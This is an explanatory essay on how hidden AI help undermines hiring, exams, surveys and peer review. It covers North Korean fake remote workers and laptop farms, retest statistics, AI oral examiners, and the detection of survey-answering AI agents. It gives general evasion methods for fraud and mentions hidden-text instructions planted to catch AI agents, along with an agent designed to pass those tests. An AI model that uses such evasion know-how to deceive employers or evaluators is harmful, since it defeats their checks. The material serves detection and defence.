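An employer may never meet a remote worker in person. North Korea exploits this by placing thousands of state-controlled workers with Western companies under other people's names, mostly in software and other IT jobs. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, cites a US Treasury estimate that such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. The FBI estimates in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) that the North Korean government takes 85% to 90% of what the workers earn.

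A proxy test-taker has to fool an examiner for a few hours, but a fake employee often has to keep up the deception for months. The fake employee has to acquire an identity, apply, pass the interviews, receive a company laptop, operate it from abroad and collect the pay. The employer could discover the fraud at any of these steps.

### Getting the offer

In June 2025 a suspicious candidate applied for a job at Nisos, an American company that investigates this kind of fraud for its clients. Nisos worked with law enforcement to string the applicant along for several months and study the group behind the application. In *People, Process, Personas*, Nisos attributes the scheme with high confidence to a North Korean state-sponsored cell of 22 operatives, but has only moderate confidence that some of them were inside North Korea.

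The cell bought real Americans' personal details from brokers for $20 to $200 an item. Background checks mostly confirm that the named person exists and has a clean record, which was true of these Americans. The operatives also fraudulently obtained driving licences through state websites and altered the photos to match whoever would appear at the interview. AI makes such forgeries easier. Microsoft (2026) saw North Korean workers use a face-swapping program to put their faces into stolen documents.

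Members of the cell also gave each other references. An employer can avoid relying on these references by phoning the applicant's supposed former company on a number the employer has looked up itself.

Between December 2024 and September 2025, the cell sent at least 166,893 applications, or about 28 per operative per day, with AI-written résumés that echoed the job adverts. TechRadar's *These actors are no longer relying solely on traditional cybercrime* reports that these led to more than 21,000 interviews and 76 offers. That is roughly one offer for every 2,200 applications. (Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives the application-to-offer rate as 0.35%, but that figure only fits offers per interview.) Employers rejected nearly every application, whether or not they suspected anything. But even a filter that stopped 99.9% of the applications would have let 167 through.

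In *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, Nisos lists several warning signs in the application it received. The résumé copied phrases from the advert, the email address was brand new, and other versions of the résumé contradicted it. Plenty of honest people use a chatbot to match their résumé to an advert, so the copied phrases are weak evidence. The applicant's claim to have used tools before they existed was stronger evidence.

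In the interviews, the candidate seemed to be reading AI answers from the screen. To test this, Nisos asked how "Hurricane George" had affected the candidate's home in Florida, and the candidate reported minor rain and wind. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the storm as invented, but Nisos calls it both fabricated and a real storm from 1998. A Hurricane Georges did hit Florida that year, so an honest Floridian might have given much the same answer. This makes the candidate's answer weaker evidence than Nisos suggests.

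For other interviews, the cell paid Americans, whom it called "natives", to appear on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers through a remote connection. A liveness check would pass the native because a real person is on camera.

### The laptop and the pay

An employer that sends a laptop to an American address expects the employee to use it there, so the worker needs somebody in the United States to receive it, plug it in and keep it online. A home or office that hosts such laptops is called a laptop farm.

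Nisos recounts that the applicant gave it a delivery address that matched neither the one on the résumé nor that of the real Floridian whose identity the cell was using. Comparing addresses is the simplest check, and it needs no technology. Nisos sent a specially prepared laptop anyway. The laptop's camera showed a closet full of devices, and Nisos counted about 40 on the network, 20 of them part of the laptop farm. When Nisos later asked for the laptop back, the worker gave another address.

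Remote-control software on a company laptop is fairly easy for an IT department to find. The farm instead used PiKVM, a small device that plugs into the laptop, sends the screen picture over the internet and passes back keystrokes and mouse movements. The laptop responds as if somebody were sitting at it. It may still record what hardware was attached, but the workers have adapted to that. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that since May they have disguised video-capture hardware as an ordinary webcam.

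AI also helps with the logistics. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes users who asked ChatGPT to write messages recruiting Americans to host laptops and to explain how to make a laptop's location look domestic. OpenAI could not determine where these users were or whether they succeeded, though their behaviour resembled the North Korean schemes.

At the last step, a payroll department could check that the bank account belongs to the employee, but this fails if somebody opened the account with the same stolen identity. The FBI notes that these workers change bank accounts unusually often, which is a more useful sign. AI seems to have changed little at this step. Security Magazine explains that US sanctions broadly prohibit paying anyone who acts for the North Korean government, so the employer may be breaking the law without knowing it.

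### The charges of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. It said the schemes had affected more than 70 American companies. Agents had also searched more than 40 known or suspected laptop farms in Texas.

According to Otto, the indictment alleges that two Americans and ten people in China used stolen or invented identities to hold remote jobs from 2019 to 2025, and collected about $3 million. Prosecutors allege that one of the Americans lent his name and a fraudulent driving licence to a worker, and that the other hosted laptops at home and received about $190,000 from five employers. They also accuse the men of filing false employment records in the names of more than 25 identity theft victims. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations.

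*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department did not respond when asked whether the indictment was connected to the Texas raids. We therefore can't assume that the $3 million came from the 187 devices.

In an earlier case, the Justice Department announced prison sentences, one of them nine years, for two Americans who had helped workers get jobs at more than 100 companies using at least 80 stolen identities. The scheme brought in more than $5 million.

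The earnings per company suggest roughly how long the deceptions last. The convicted pair's scheme earned about $50,000 per company, and the one in the new indictment allegedly earned about $43,000. At a salary of $100,000, that is five or six months' pay. Crowell & Moring describe a group of cases from November 2025 in which $2.2 million came from 136 companies, or only about $16,000 each. Many of those employers may have noticed something within weeks, or the jobs may have been short contracts.

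Prosecutions on this scale remove only a small part of the business. The alleged $3 million, earned over several years, is less than 0.4% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. CrowdStrike, which helped the investigators, expects a raid on a laptop farm to have only a limited, local effect. The FBI reports that workers now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each. The Texas figures fit this, with 187 devices across 40 homes, an average of fewer than five per home.

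### Good work by the wrong person

A fake employee needs hidden AI help every working day, while an exam candidate needs it only until they hand in their answers. Anthropic (2025) investigated North Korean operators who used its Claude models, and found that about 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. Most of it was programming, and about 10% was interview preparation. The operators seemed unable to write code, fix errors or send a professional email without help, and in one of Anthropic's simulated examples a worker asks what a smiley means.

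North Korean IT workers using AI models passed technical interviews and, by Anthropic's account, delivered work that satisfied their employers. Anthropic calls this competence "simulated rather than possessed". North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out, but AI models remove much of that limit.

Anthropic may have underestimated the workers' skill, because it saw what they asked Claude but not what they could do alone, and skilled programmers in a hurry also ask models basic questions. It also relied on public reporting for the claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. But even if the workers were more skilled than Anthropic thought, their employers evidently could not tell from the work how much of it came from a model.

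Other workers are competent themselves, or hire people who are. Nisos found three arrangements:

| Person the employer sees | Person who does the work | Who gets the pay |
|---|---|---|
| Paid American | Operative | Split, probably half each |
| Operative | Operative | Operative |
| Operative | Outside freelancer | Operative, after paying the freelancer |

The FBI says freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, are increasingly doing remote employees' work for a fraction of the salary. So good work does not show that an employee is who they claim to be. An American could even apply under their own name, with a genuine passport, and pass every identity check without doing any of the work.

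Apart from the sanctions, hiring these workers can do harm even when the employer is happy with their work. The FBI says they almost always take company data, if only because most have to record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working. Some have demanded money after being fired, threatening to publish what they took. The person whose identity a worker used may also have to explain to the tax authorities a salary they never received.

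### Evidence that builds up after hiring

An employer soon has months of data on a worker, far more than the few hours an exam board has on a candidate. Microsoft (2026) observed a spike in "impossible travel" alerts during such workers' first months. These alerts appear when an account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. Microsoft also saw new employees set up payroll details from internet addresses it had already linked to North Korean activity, which is much stronger evidence than the travel alerts.

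IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes five cases that the security company Huntress handled that year. In one, a partner firm in Australia became suspicious of three employees who presented themselves as Chinese. Six months of logs showed that less than half of each account's activity fell within expected working hours. Activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, but also in Seoul and Tokyo, and mid-to-late morning in Sydney, so the hour alone doesn't point to North Korea.

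Two employees at the same company had submitted photos of Chinese identity cards, and identical physical damage on the backs showed that both were photos of the same card. Someone checking either file alone could have missed this, just as a marker who reads one essay at a time can miss a shared script.

The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means combining many weak signs throughout a person's employment. As with flags in an exam, the strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the signs are independent. Suppose one remote employee in 500 is a fake, and a company sees three signs in one employee that are each ten times as common among fakes as among honest workers. The probability that this employee is a fake rises from 0.2% to about 67% if the signs are independent, but only to about 2% if the second and third add nothing to the first.

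An honest employee who is quietly spending the winter with family abroad may use a VPN, work odd hours and trigger travel alerts. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and filtering out qualified applicants.

### What each countermeasure can stop

| Measure | What it disrupts | How a worker can get around it | Cost to honest remote workers |
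|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check in person | Stolen identity, stand-in at interview | Pay an American to attend | Travel, especially hard for carers and some disabled people |
| Laptop delivered only to a verified address, or collected in person | Shipment to a farm | Use the host's address from the start | Delays for people who have moved or are staying elsewhere |
| Checks on the laptop's location and attached hardware | Remote access | Keep it at the claimed address and disguise the hardware | Less privacy, false alarms from travel and VPNs |
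| Limited access for new employees | Data theft, but not the salary | Wait | A slower start |

An in-person identity check may be easy to evade by hiring a stand-in. Nisos found that the cell paid Americans $300 to take a drug test in a worker's place. If sending someone to show a passport at an office costs about the same, that is little compared with a salary of thousands a month. The check is much more useful if it is tied to the work, for example if new employees spend their first week in the office on the laptop they will take home. A stand-in would then have to do the job for a week, and colleagues would know what face and voice to expect on later calls. This is a reasonable request for a job with access to patient records or payment systems, if the employer pays for the trip, but for a two-week freelance contract it would probably exclude more honest people than fakes.

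Controlled shipping burdens honest workers less and would have caught the applicant to Nisos, but it wouldn't catch a host who lives at the address on the application. Some years ago, the trade newsletter WTTL summarised official advice to check laptops' locations regularly against employees' addresses. These checks have the same weakness, and small laptop farms make it worse because an employer sees only its own laptop and not the four others in the closet. A security company that monitors many employers' machines is more likely to notice that several of them share a home internet connection.

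Limiting what all new employees can open for their first two or three months doesn't catch impostors, but it reduces the damage they can do during the period when Microsoft saw the travel alerts, without accusing anyone.

Screening by name or nationality is best avoided. The FBI calls lists of banned names unreliable and points out that they can block the people whose identities were stolen. It suggests that those people protect themselves by placing a "Self Lock" through E-Verify, the government's system for checking the right to work, though this can help only when the employer uses E-Verify.

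## Supervised retests and tasks that allow AI

Testing bodies use verification tests, in which a candidate who did well on an unsupervised test answers a few similar questions under supervision. The testing body then checks whether the same ability could plausibly produce both scores. An employer can make a much longer comparison by bringing a new remote worker into the office for a week and comparing their work there with the skills they showed remotely.

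Most of the detectors described so far get weaker as AI improves. Person-fit statistics, for instance, can't distinguish a chatbot's perfect answers from an excellent student's. A verification test compares what candidates achieved at home with what they can do unaided, so help from a stronger model widens the gap.

### Comparing two scores

The usual statistic comes from a 2010 paper by Guo and Drasgow:

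$$z = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

θ₁ is the ability estimate from the unsupervised test and θ₂ the estimate from the supervised one. Each SE is a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. Suppose a candidate gets 1.4 at home and 0.3 under supervision, both with a standard error of 0.35. The gap is 1.1, the denominator is about 0.495, and z is about 2.2. If the candidate's ability was the same both times, a drop at least this large would happen about 1.3% of the time. A programme would flag this candidate if it used a cutoff of 1.64, which gives a 5% false positive rate, but not if it used 2.33, which gives a 1% rate.

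Doubling the length of the supervised test would cut its standard error to about 0.25. The same gap would then give a z of about 2.6, enough for a flag in both programmes.

The formula assumes that luck was as likely to lower the first score as to raise it. But candidates invited because they scored well are somewhat more likely to have had good luck than bad. If ability has a standard deviation of 1, an honest candidate who scores 1.4 has an expected true ability of about 1.25. The chance of falsely flagging that candidate at the stricter cutoff then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

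Practice can raise scores on a supervised retest. Nye, Do and colleagues (2008) analysed the results of 856 European job applicants who took a test of perceptual speed unsupervised and then a parallel version under supervision. They found no sign of cheating, and scores rose on the supervised test, whereas cheating on the first test would have made them fall. If applicants improved with practice, the improvement could have hidden a modest amount of cheating.

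### How much cheating it catches

Sanz and colleagues simulated an English listening test with 20 unsupervised questions followed by 10 supervised ones. At the 1% cutoff, the z statistic wrongly flagged an average of 1.2% of honest candidates. The share of cheats it caught depended on their true ability and on how far the help had raised their performance, both in standard deviations:

| True ability | Raised by 0.5 | Raised by 1 | Raised by 1.5 | Raised by 2 |
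|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 11% | 46% | 86% | 95% |
| 1 (high) | 7% | 20% | 33% | 46% |

Able candidates were harder to catch because the test had few hard questions. The hardest question in the pool had a difficulty of 1.16, so the test could barely distinguish an ability of 2 from an ability of 3.

Guo and Drasgow found that z did better than a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better two separate abilities explain the answers than a single ability does. Sanz and colleagues used a more standard version of that test and found it slightly better than z. A version corrected for short tests did best, but on average it caught only about 2.6 percentage points more cheating than z.

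The number of questions matters far more than the choice of statistic. In *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications*, Aguado, Vidal and colleagues (2018) simulated an English grammar test with about twice as many questions in its pool as the listening test and 30 questions in its unsupervised stage. The same z statistic detected 60% of candidates who raised their performance from 1 to 2, three times the share it detected in the listening test.

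The supervised test can stop once further answers are unlikely to change the verdict. *Unproctored Internet test verification* (Makransky and Glas, 2011) proposed a variable-length test of this kind, which was a little over a quarter as long as a fixed-length test with the same power.

### Why the supervised score alone may be enough

Aguado and colleagues also tried the method on real job applicants in Spain in 2012 and 2013. Of the 3,486 who took the grammar test unsupervised, 954 reached the supervised stage, which nobody had warned them about. The statistic flagged 132 of them, or 14%. On the ten supervised questions, this group's average ability estimate fell from 1.81 to −0.24. After 20 more questions it rose to 0.32, so the short test had exaggerated the drop. However, the statistic still flagged all but five of the 132 on the longer test.

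A drop like this doesn't prove that a candidate cheated. Aguado and colleagues mention changes in anxiety and luck on the first test as other possible causes. They also found that flagged candidates spent almost six seconds longer on each supervised question than expected for the ability they had shown at home. The extra time confirms that these candidates found the questions hard, but it doesn't explain why they did so well on the first test.

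In this procedure, candidates who are not flagged keep their unsupervised score, because it comes from a longer test and is more precise. But many cheats are not flagged. In the simulated listening test, an average candidate had a 54% chance of keeping the inflated score if the help was worth one standard deviation, and an 89% chance if it was worth half a standard deviation.

The alternative is to give everyone who passes the first stage a full supervised test and ignore the earlier score. Aguado and colleagues recommend this only for organisations that can't tolerate the errors of the shorter check, since a full test costs more and exposes more questions to theft. But once a candidate is in the room, a short test saves little time. The Spanish applicants took roughly 20 seconds per question, so 20 extra questions would have added about seven minutes.

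If the testing body uses only the supervised score, it also doesn't have to decide who cheated. A candidate who does badly under supervision gets a low score without anyone having to accuse them of cheating.

The unsupervised test can still do harm if it determines who is invited to the supervised retest, as it often does in hiring. A programme can reduce this harm by setting a low pass mark for the first stage, but it must then pay for more supervised places.

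### Asking candidates to explain their work

A short retest doesn't suit a dissertation or a design project that took weeks. An examiner can instead question the candidate about the work, for example by asking why they chose one method over another. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) say they began doing this at New York University because their students handed in good project analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision they had supposedly made when questioned in class.

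An oral exam measures whether candidates understand the work, which doesn't quite establish that they produced it. A student who carefully studied a report written by a chatbot could pass, while one who wrote their own could fail because of nerves or weak spoken English. One NYU student reported sometimes knowing the material but struggling to express it in English under pressure. Messick would have called this construct-irrelevant difficulty, unless the exam was meant to test spoken English.

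Human examiners are also inconsistent, as some are stricter than others. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reviews research on this "hawk-dove effect", which changed about one pass/fail outcome in 25 in a British clinical exam for doctors.

Shared marking criteria help, and some instructors go further by reading their questions from a script. But a strict script leaves little room for the follow-up questions that make an oral exam useful. Oral examiners also usually know whom they are marking. Proctors at Duolingo treated false alerts differently depending on the candidate's nationality, so a programme should check its oral marks for similar patterns.

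The other obstacle is cost. Challen and Zilles cite a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human examiners at $25 an hour would have cost $750 for 36 students, or about $21 each. Having AI models mark the transcripts cost about $0.29 per student, which is 73 times cheaper but excludes the $99 monthly subscription for the voice system. With one month's subscription included, the AI exam was about seven times cheaper. They project a similar ratio for 1,000 students, at $3,400 for AI and $25,000 for human examiners.

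### Trials of AI examiners

The NYU system gave a course's final exam to 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. An AI voice asked each student about their own project and then about a business case from the course. Three models from different companies independently marked the transcript on five criteria, then received each other's marks and reasons and revised their own. All three gave the same mark 29% of the time before revising and 74% afterwards in the autumn, and 49% before and 86% afterwards in the spring.

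The later figures are weak evidence of reliability, because markers who see each other's marks may converge whether or not they are right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the autumn exams. The instructor was more lenient than most of the models, but accepted most of their stricter marks after reading the evidence given for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this was not a controlled validation.

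The AI examiner also failed to follow its instruction to choose one of eight business cases at random. It picked the same case in six of the first seven exams, so early candidates could have told later ones what to prepare. In the spring, ordinary computer code chose the case instead.

A more serious weakness is that students take the exam from home (Fortune, 2026), although they have to record themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that students can't improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they didn't do, but a live AI assistant with a copy of the project report might well be able to. The examiner originally interrupted after five seconds of silence, which students found stressful, and the researchers now plan to allow 30. The longer pause is fairer to people who think slowly, but it also gives candidates plenty of time to use one of the interview assistants described earlier,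 which respond in about three seconds.

Students' opinions improved between the two terms, as the researchers fixed faults like the examiner asking several questions at once. The share who found the exam more stressful than a written one fell from 83% to 63%, and the share who considered the examiner fair rose from 33% to 56%. In both terms, about two thirds or more felt that the exam tested their actual understanding.

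Challen and Zilles tried a typed interview with 11 students at the University of Illinois in spring 2026. The grades didn't count, and the median cost was $0.27 per attempt. One AI agent interviewed the student, while a second held the marking criteria, graded the answers and told the first what to ask next. Students couldn't trick the interviewer into revealing the criteria because it didn't have them. In the last trial, students used locked-down computers under supervision, which made it much harder to pass the questions to another AI.

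Before the course, the researchers tested the system on 11 simulated students, some of whom tried to manipulate it. The topic was an invented scientific procedure, so the models playing ignorant students couldn't draw on real knowledge. The system passed all 619 automated checks. After the course, a different model re-marked 40 real attempts and gave the same grade in only 35% of them. The live examiner awarded the top grade 20 times, and the second marker awarded it twice.

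When the original model re-marked the complete transcripts, its grades also differed from its live ones about two thirds of the time. So the main problem was the live grading rather than the choice of model. During the conversation, the examiner had given students credit for points that its own questions had prompted. The simulated students hadn't exposed this fault because they didn't include one who knew everything but volunteered nothing. Human marking didn't provide a firm standard either, since Challen and Zilles agreed on only six of ten transcripts.

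Neither trial included a group known to have had hidden help, so nobody knows how many of these students an AI oral exam would catch or how many honest ones it would wrongly flag. The evidence supports using these systems for practice or for choosing which candidates a person should question in a supervised room, but not yet for deciding who gets a licence.

### Changing the task instead of the rules

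Many universities have responded to AI by telling students what AI use is allowed, for instance with a "traffic light" label on each assignment. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call this a discursive change, because it changes only the instructions, which students can ignore. They contrast it with structural changes, which alter the task so that its validity doesn't depend on students following the rules. An instructor might replace an unsupervised essay with one that students write in class, or have students build on earlier work in a supervised discussion.

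Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, reports Corbin and colleagues' argument that discursive changes, such as AI bans, assume that students understand the rules, that they follow them despite strong incentives not to, and that somebody can check. With a take-home essay, usually nobody can check whether students followed an AI ban. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion" because a red label looks like a traffic light but nobody enforces it.

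Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, agrees with much of this but doubts that structural changes will work for large classes. Tracking how each student's work develops takes a lot of staff time, so big courses tend to do it through online platforms, where students can also use AI. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* raises the possibility that AI browsers can complete an assignment on such a platform without the student's involvement.

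Carrigan also defends clear rules. Many students want to learn and behave honestly, and clear rules help them do so. Rules also make misconduct easier to define when a university has to investigate it. There is some evidence that warnings affect behaviour too. Podium's short message about monitoring sharply reduced highly suspicious sessions. But a traffic-light label, unlike that message, doesn't warn candidates that someone is watching.

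Corbin and colleagues are right that a high-stakes score shouldn't depend on candidates choosing to obey the rules, but not every closed exam needs to be replaced with a more open task. A test may have to establish whether a nurse can recognise a dangerous dose in an emergency, whether an interpreter can follow a witness in court, or whether an eight-year-old can read. AI can answer ordinary written questions on all of these, and questions strange enough to prevent that would test something else. Allowing AI would defeat the purpose, because these tests are meant to measure what the person can do alone.

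In these cases, the structural change has to be to the room and the equipment, which the distinction allows. Corbin and colleagues discuss the University of Sydney's "two-lane approach", which separates secure, in-person assessments from open ones where the university doesn't control AI use. They point out that the open lane also needs redesign, since calling an old assignment "open" doesn't make its grade meaningful.

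### When candidates may use AI

If people will use AI at work, a test that permits it may resemble the job more closely, but it measures a different construct from a test that forbids it. The score depends on what candidates ask the model to do, whether they notice its mistakes, what they add themselves, and which model they use. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how well they will work with next year's model, which may no longer make the mistakes they were good at catching.

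A task also has to leave something for the candidate to do. Anthropic found with its take-home test that a task can't rank people if their best strategy is to hand all of it to the model. Zeinfeld and colleagues' results on a school chemistry test show how this would affect ordinary questions. Students got question 20 right 55% of the time, and questions that split a group nearly in half have the most potential to separate strong candidates from weak ones. But the six chatbots got question 20 right every time, so it would separate nobody if everyone submitted a chatbot's answers.

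Candidates who copied the chatbots' answers would still get different results on question 15, because the chatbots got it right on some attempts and wrong on others. But those differences would depend on which model each candidate had used, and on luck.

When a task allows AI, unequal access to models can decide who wins. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete for 100 places, and their own ability is normally distributed. Half have a free model that performs half a standard deviation above the average candidate, and the other half pay for one that performs 1.5 standard deviations above. Each candidate submits either their own work or the model's, whichever is better. About 33 people in each half beat the paid model on their own and win places. The other 34 places go to people who submit the paid model's work and are tied at 1.5, so the half who paid take two thirds of the places.

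A testing body can remove most of this advantage by giving everyone the same model on its own computers, although people who already use that model every day would still have an edge. The testing body would also have a record of what each candidate asked. The test would need as much supervision as before, because a candidate who secretly consulted a stronger model would again have hidden AI help.

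A testing body could also give every candidate the same AI-written answer and ask them to find the mistakes. It would choose the mistakes itself, so it could measure how hard each one is to find, as it does with ordinary questions. This would test only the checking part of the job, but that may be the most important part for an engineer who reviews AI-written code or a translator who corrects machine output.

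### Questions that AI can't answer

A test made of questions that only people can answer would need much less supervision. Zeinfeld and colleagues' method can identify possible questions for such a test. Students did better than the chatbots on eight of the 22 chemistry questions. The chatbots did worst on question 22, which they got right 24% of the time, compared with 66% for students. An individual question can remain hard for newer models. If the six chatbots contributed equally to the 24% figure, the three newer ones, all released in late 2025, must have got question 22 wrong more than half the time on average.

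But a few such questions don't protect the rest of the test, because candidates can answer them alone and use AI for the others. An average student who answered those eight questions unaided and gave the other 14 to a chatbot would be expected to score 87%, compared with 71% for the student alone and 76% for the chatbots. The student would have to know which questions to hand over, but could use the weaknesses that the experts identified, such as diagrams that leave things out, as a guide.

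Choosing questions because AI fails them can also make a test worse. Two of the chemistry questions seem to have been hard for chatbots partly because the wording was subtle. Filling a test with questions like that could penalise honest candidates who know the chemistry but are working in a second language.

The greatest difficulty is that the questions go out of date quickly. On the reasoning test that Podium's researchers described, OpenAI's models went from near the bottom to near the top in less than two years. The second version of Anthropic's take-home test lasted only several months. A licensing board normally has to try out new questions on real candidates before counting them towards a score, and a model that can answer them could be released in the meantime. The board could repeat Zeinfeld and colleagues' analysis shortly before each exam, but a model released the following week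 could still make the results obsolete.

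## What test security teaches about other evaluations

Psychologists who analyse survey answers, conference committees that review papers and companies that test AI models all draw conclusions from work they may not have watched being done. Like an exam score, their conclusions can be wrong because someone else did the work or because the person or model being assessed already knew the answers.

### Survey participants who let an AI answer

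Many researchers recruit participants through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people small sums to answer surveys or take part in experiments at home. These studies resemble unsupervised tests, except that most survey questions have no right answer. Hidden AI help usually raises an exam score, but AI-written survey answers can shift a result in either direction.

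Surveys have long included attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these checks to catch people who weren't concentrating or had misunderstood, and that a language model can reliably follow such instructions. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself, and had it answer surveys as invented people of various ages, incomes and levels of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It could also guess what the researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. Such answers can make a study show an effect that doesn't exist, whereas random answers usually hide a real effect.

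Westwood showed that such an agent can work, but not how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argued that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a fake account going on a platform that checks devices and compares behaviour across surveys. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) They also distinguished agents from people who use a chatbot for some answers, a practice that seems common. Westwood cites a 2024 sample of Prolific participants in which 34.3% reported using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have been using a translator.

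The best evidence on agents comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into one survey, gave it to 211 people in person, and kept the five tests that these people rarely failed but commercial AI agents often failed. One checks for unusually fast or regular typing, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that software reads but people don't see.

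| Who answered | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 8.6% to 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents working alone | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, with a person helping | 67% |
| An agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% |

More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the discarded tests. A researcher without a group of known humans would have mistaken many of them for machines.

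If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, agents made up about 4% of the Prolific sample ((6.0 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4)) and about 40% of the MTurk sample. The Prolific flag rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate, so the Prolific sample may have contained no agents. Both estimates could be too high because people at home also paste text and look things up. The 2.4% may be too low because it comes from the 211 people whose results were used to choose which tests to keep.

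Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that found even less AI use. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, while real chatbots did better than people on the same survey, so the researchers suspect scripted bots rather than chatbots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and hasn't let outsiders test the detector. Some apparent bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who traced some of them to people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money.

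The agent that evaded every test cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money from surveys. An exam board cannot assume that cost will deter candidates in the same way, since some LSAT candidates reportedly paid $8,000 or more for help.

Survey researchers do have one advantage over exam boards. They can leave out a suspicious response without accusing anyone or ending a career, so a false alarm does them little harm. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the MTurk sample rated how ethical it is to use AI in surveys at 2.33 on average, against 0.86 for people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

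### When the control group uses AI too

Leaving people out is riskier in an experiment, and hidden AI use does particular damage to experiments about AI. Suppose a trial compares people who may use a model on a task with a control group who may not. People with the model average 70 points and people without it average 50, so the true effect is 20 points. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses the same model and gains just as much from it, the trial measures only

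$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

| Controls who secretly use AI | Control group's average | Measured effect | Participants needed, compared with a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| 10% | 52 | 18 | 1.2 times as many |
| 30% | 56 | 14 | 2 times as many |
| 45% | 59 | 11 | 3.3 times as many |

The last column rises so quickly because the number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with 1/(1 − *c*)².

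Removing the suspected AI users may hardly help. Suppose that 30% of the control group use AI, that they are the weakest 30%, and that unaided scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the researchers identify and drop all of them, the remaining controls average 55 instead of 50, because only the stronger ones are left. The measured effect is then 15 points, barely better than the 14 measured without removing anyone.

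Researchers could instead keep everybody and divide the measured effect by (1 − *c*), but they would need to know *c*. If 30% use AI and only 10% admit it, the corrected effect is 14/0.9, or 15.6 points. Supervising the control group is safer, though it gives up much of the convenience of recruiting online.

Hidden AI help can also distort a human baseline, which is the human score on a task that evaluators compare with a model's score. If some of the people submit the model's own answers, the model's lead shrinks and it looks less capable than it is. In a trial that tests whether a model helps novices do something dangerous, secret AI use in the control group would make the model look less helpful, and therefore safer, than it is.

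### Papers that their authors may not understand

A mathematical proof is valid whether a person or an AI found it, so a conference can be right to accept AI-generated results. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI for its 2027 edition if they disclose substantive use. But STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and would then be unable to answer basic questions about their own talk.

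The organisers also feared they would get too many papers. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list shows 1,665, despite a new limit of five papers per author.

The main check on understanding is the 20- to 30-minute video that STOC's *Call for Papers* requires with every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to appear on screen and give the talk, but allow AI to help with the slides. If the authors don't upload a video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

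The video was due two weeks after the paper, so an author who had left the proof to a model had time to learn it. That suits STOC's purpose of having speakers who understand their results, but it means the video can't show who found the proof. The video also tests only one author, and nobody can interrupt with a question. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, predicts that faking a video of an author would cost too much for now and that viewers would easily notice an AI-written script. Both predictions seem optimistic, since criminals already use synthetic video in live calls and an author who reads a script aloud doesn't need to fake the video.

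The post also raises the concern that the videos will count against non-native English speakers. This concern has some basis in the rules, which allow reviewers to reject a paper solely for a poor talk, although STOC also calls the paper the main thing under review. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Watching each of the 1,665 videos once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but a committee short of time may watch only the videos of papers it already suspects, and its suspicions can be biased.

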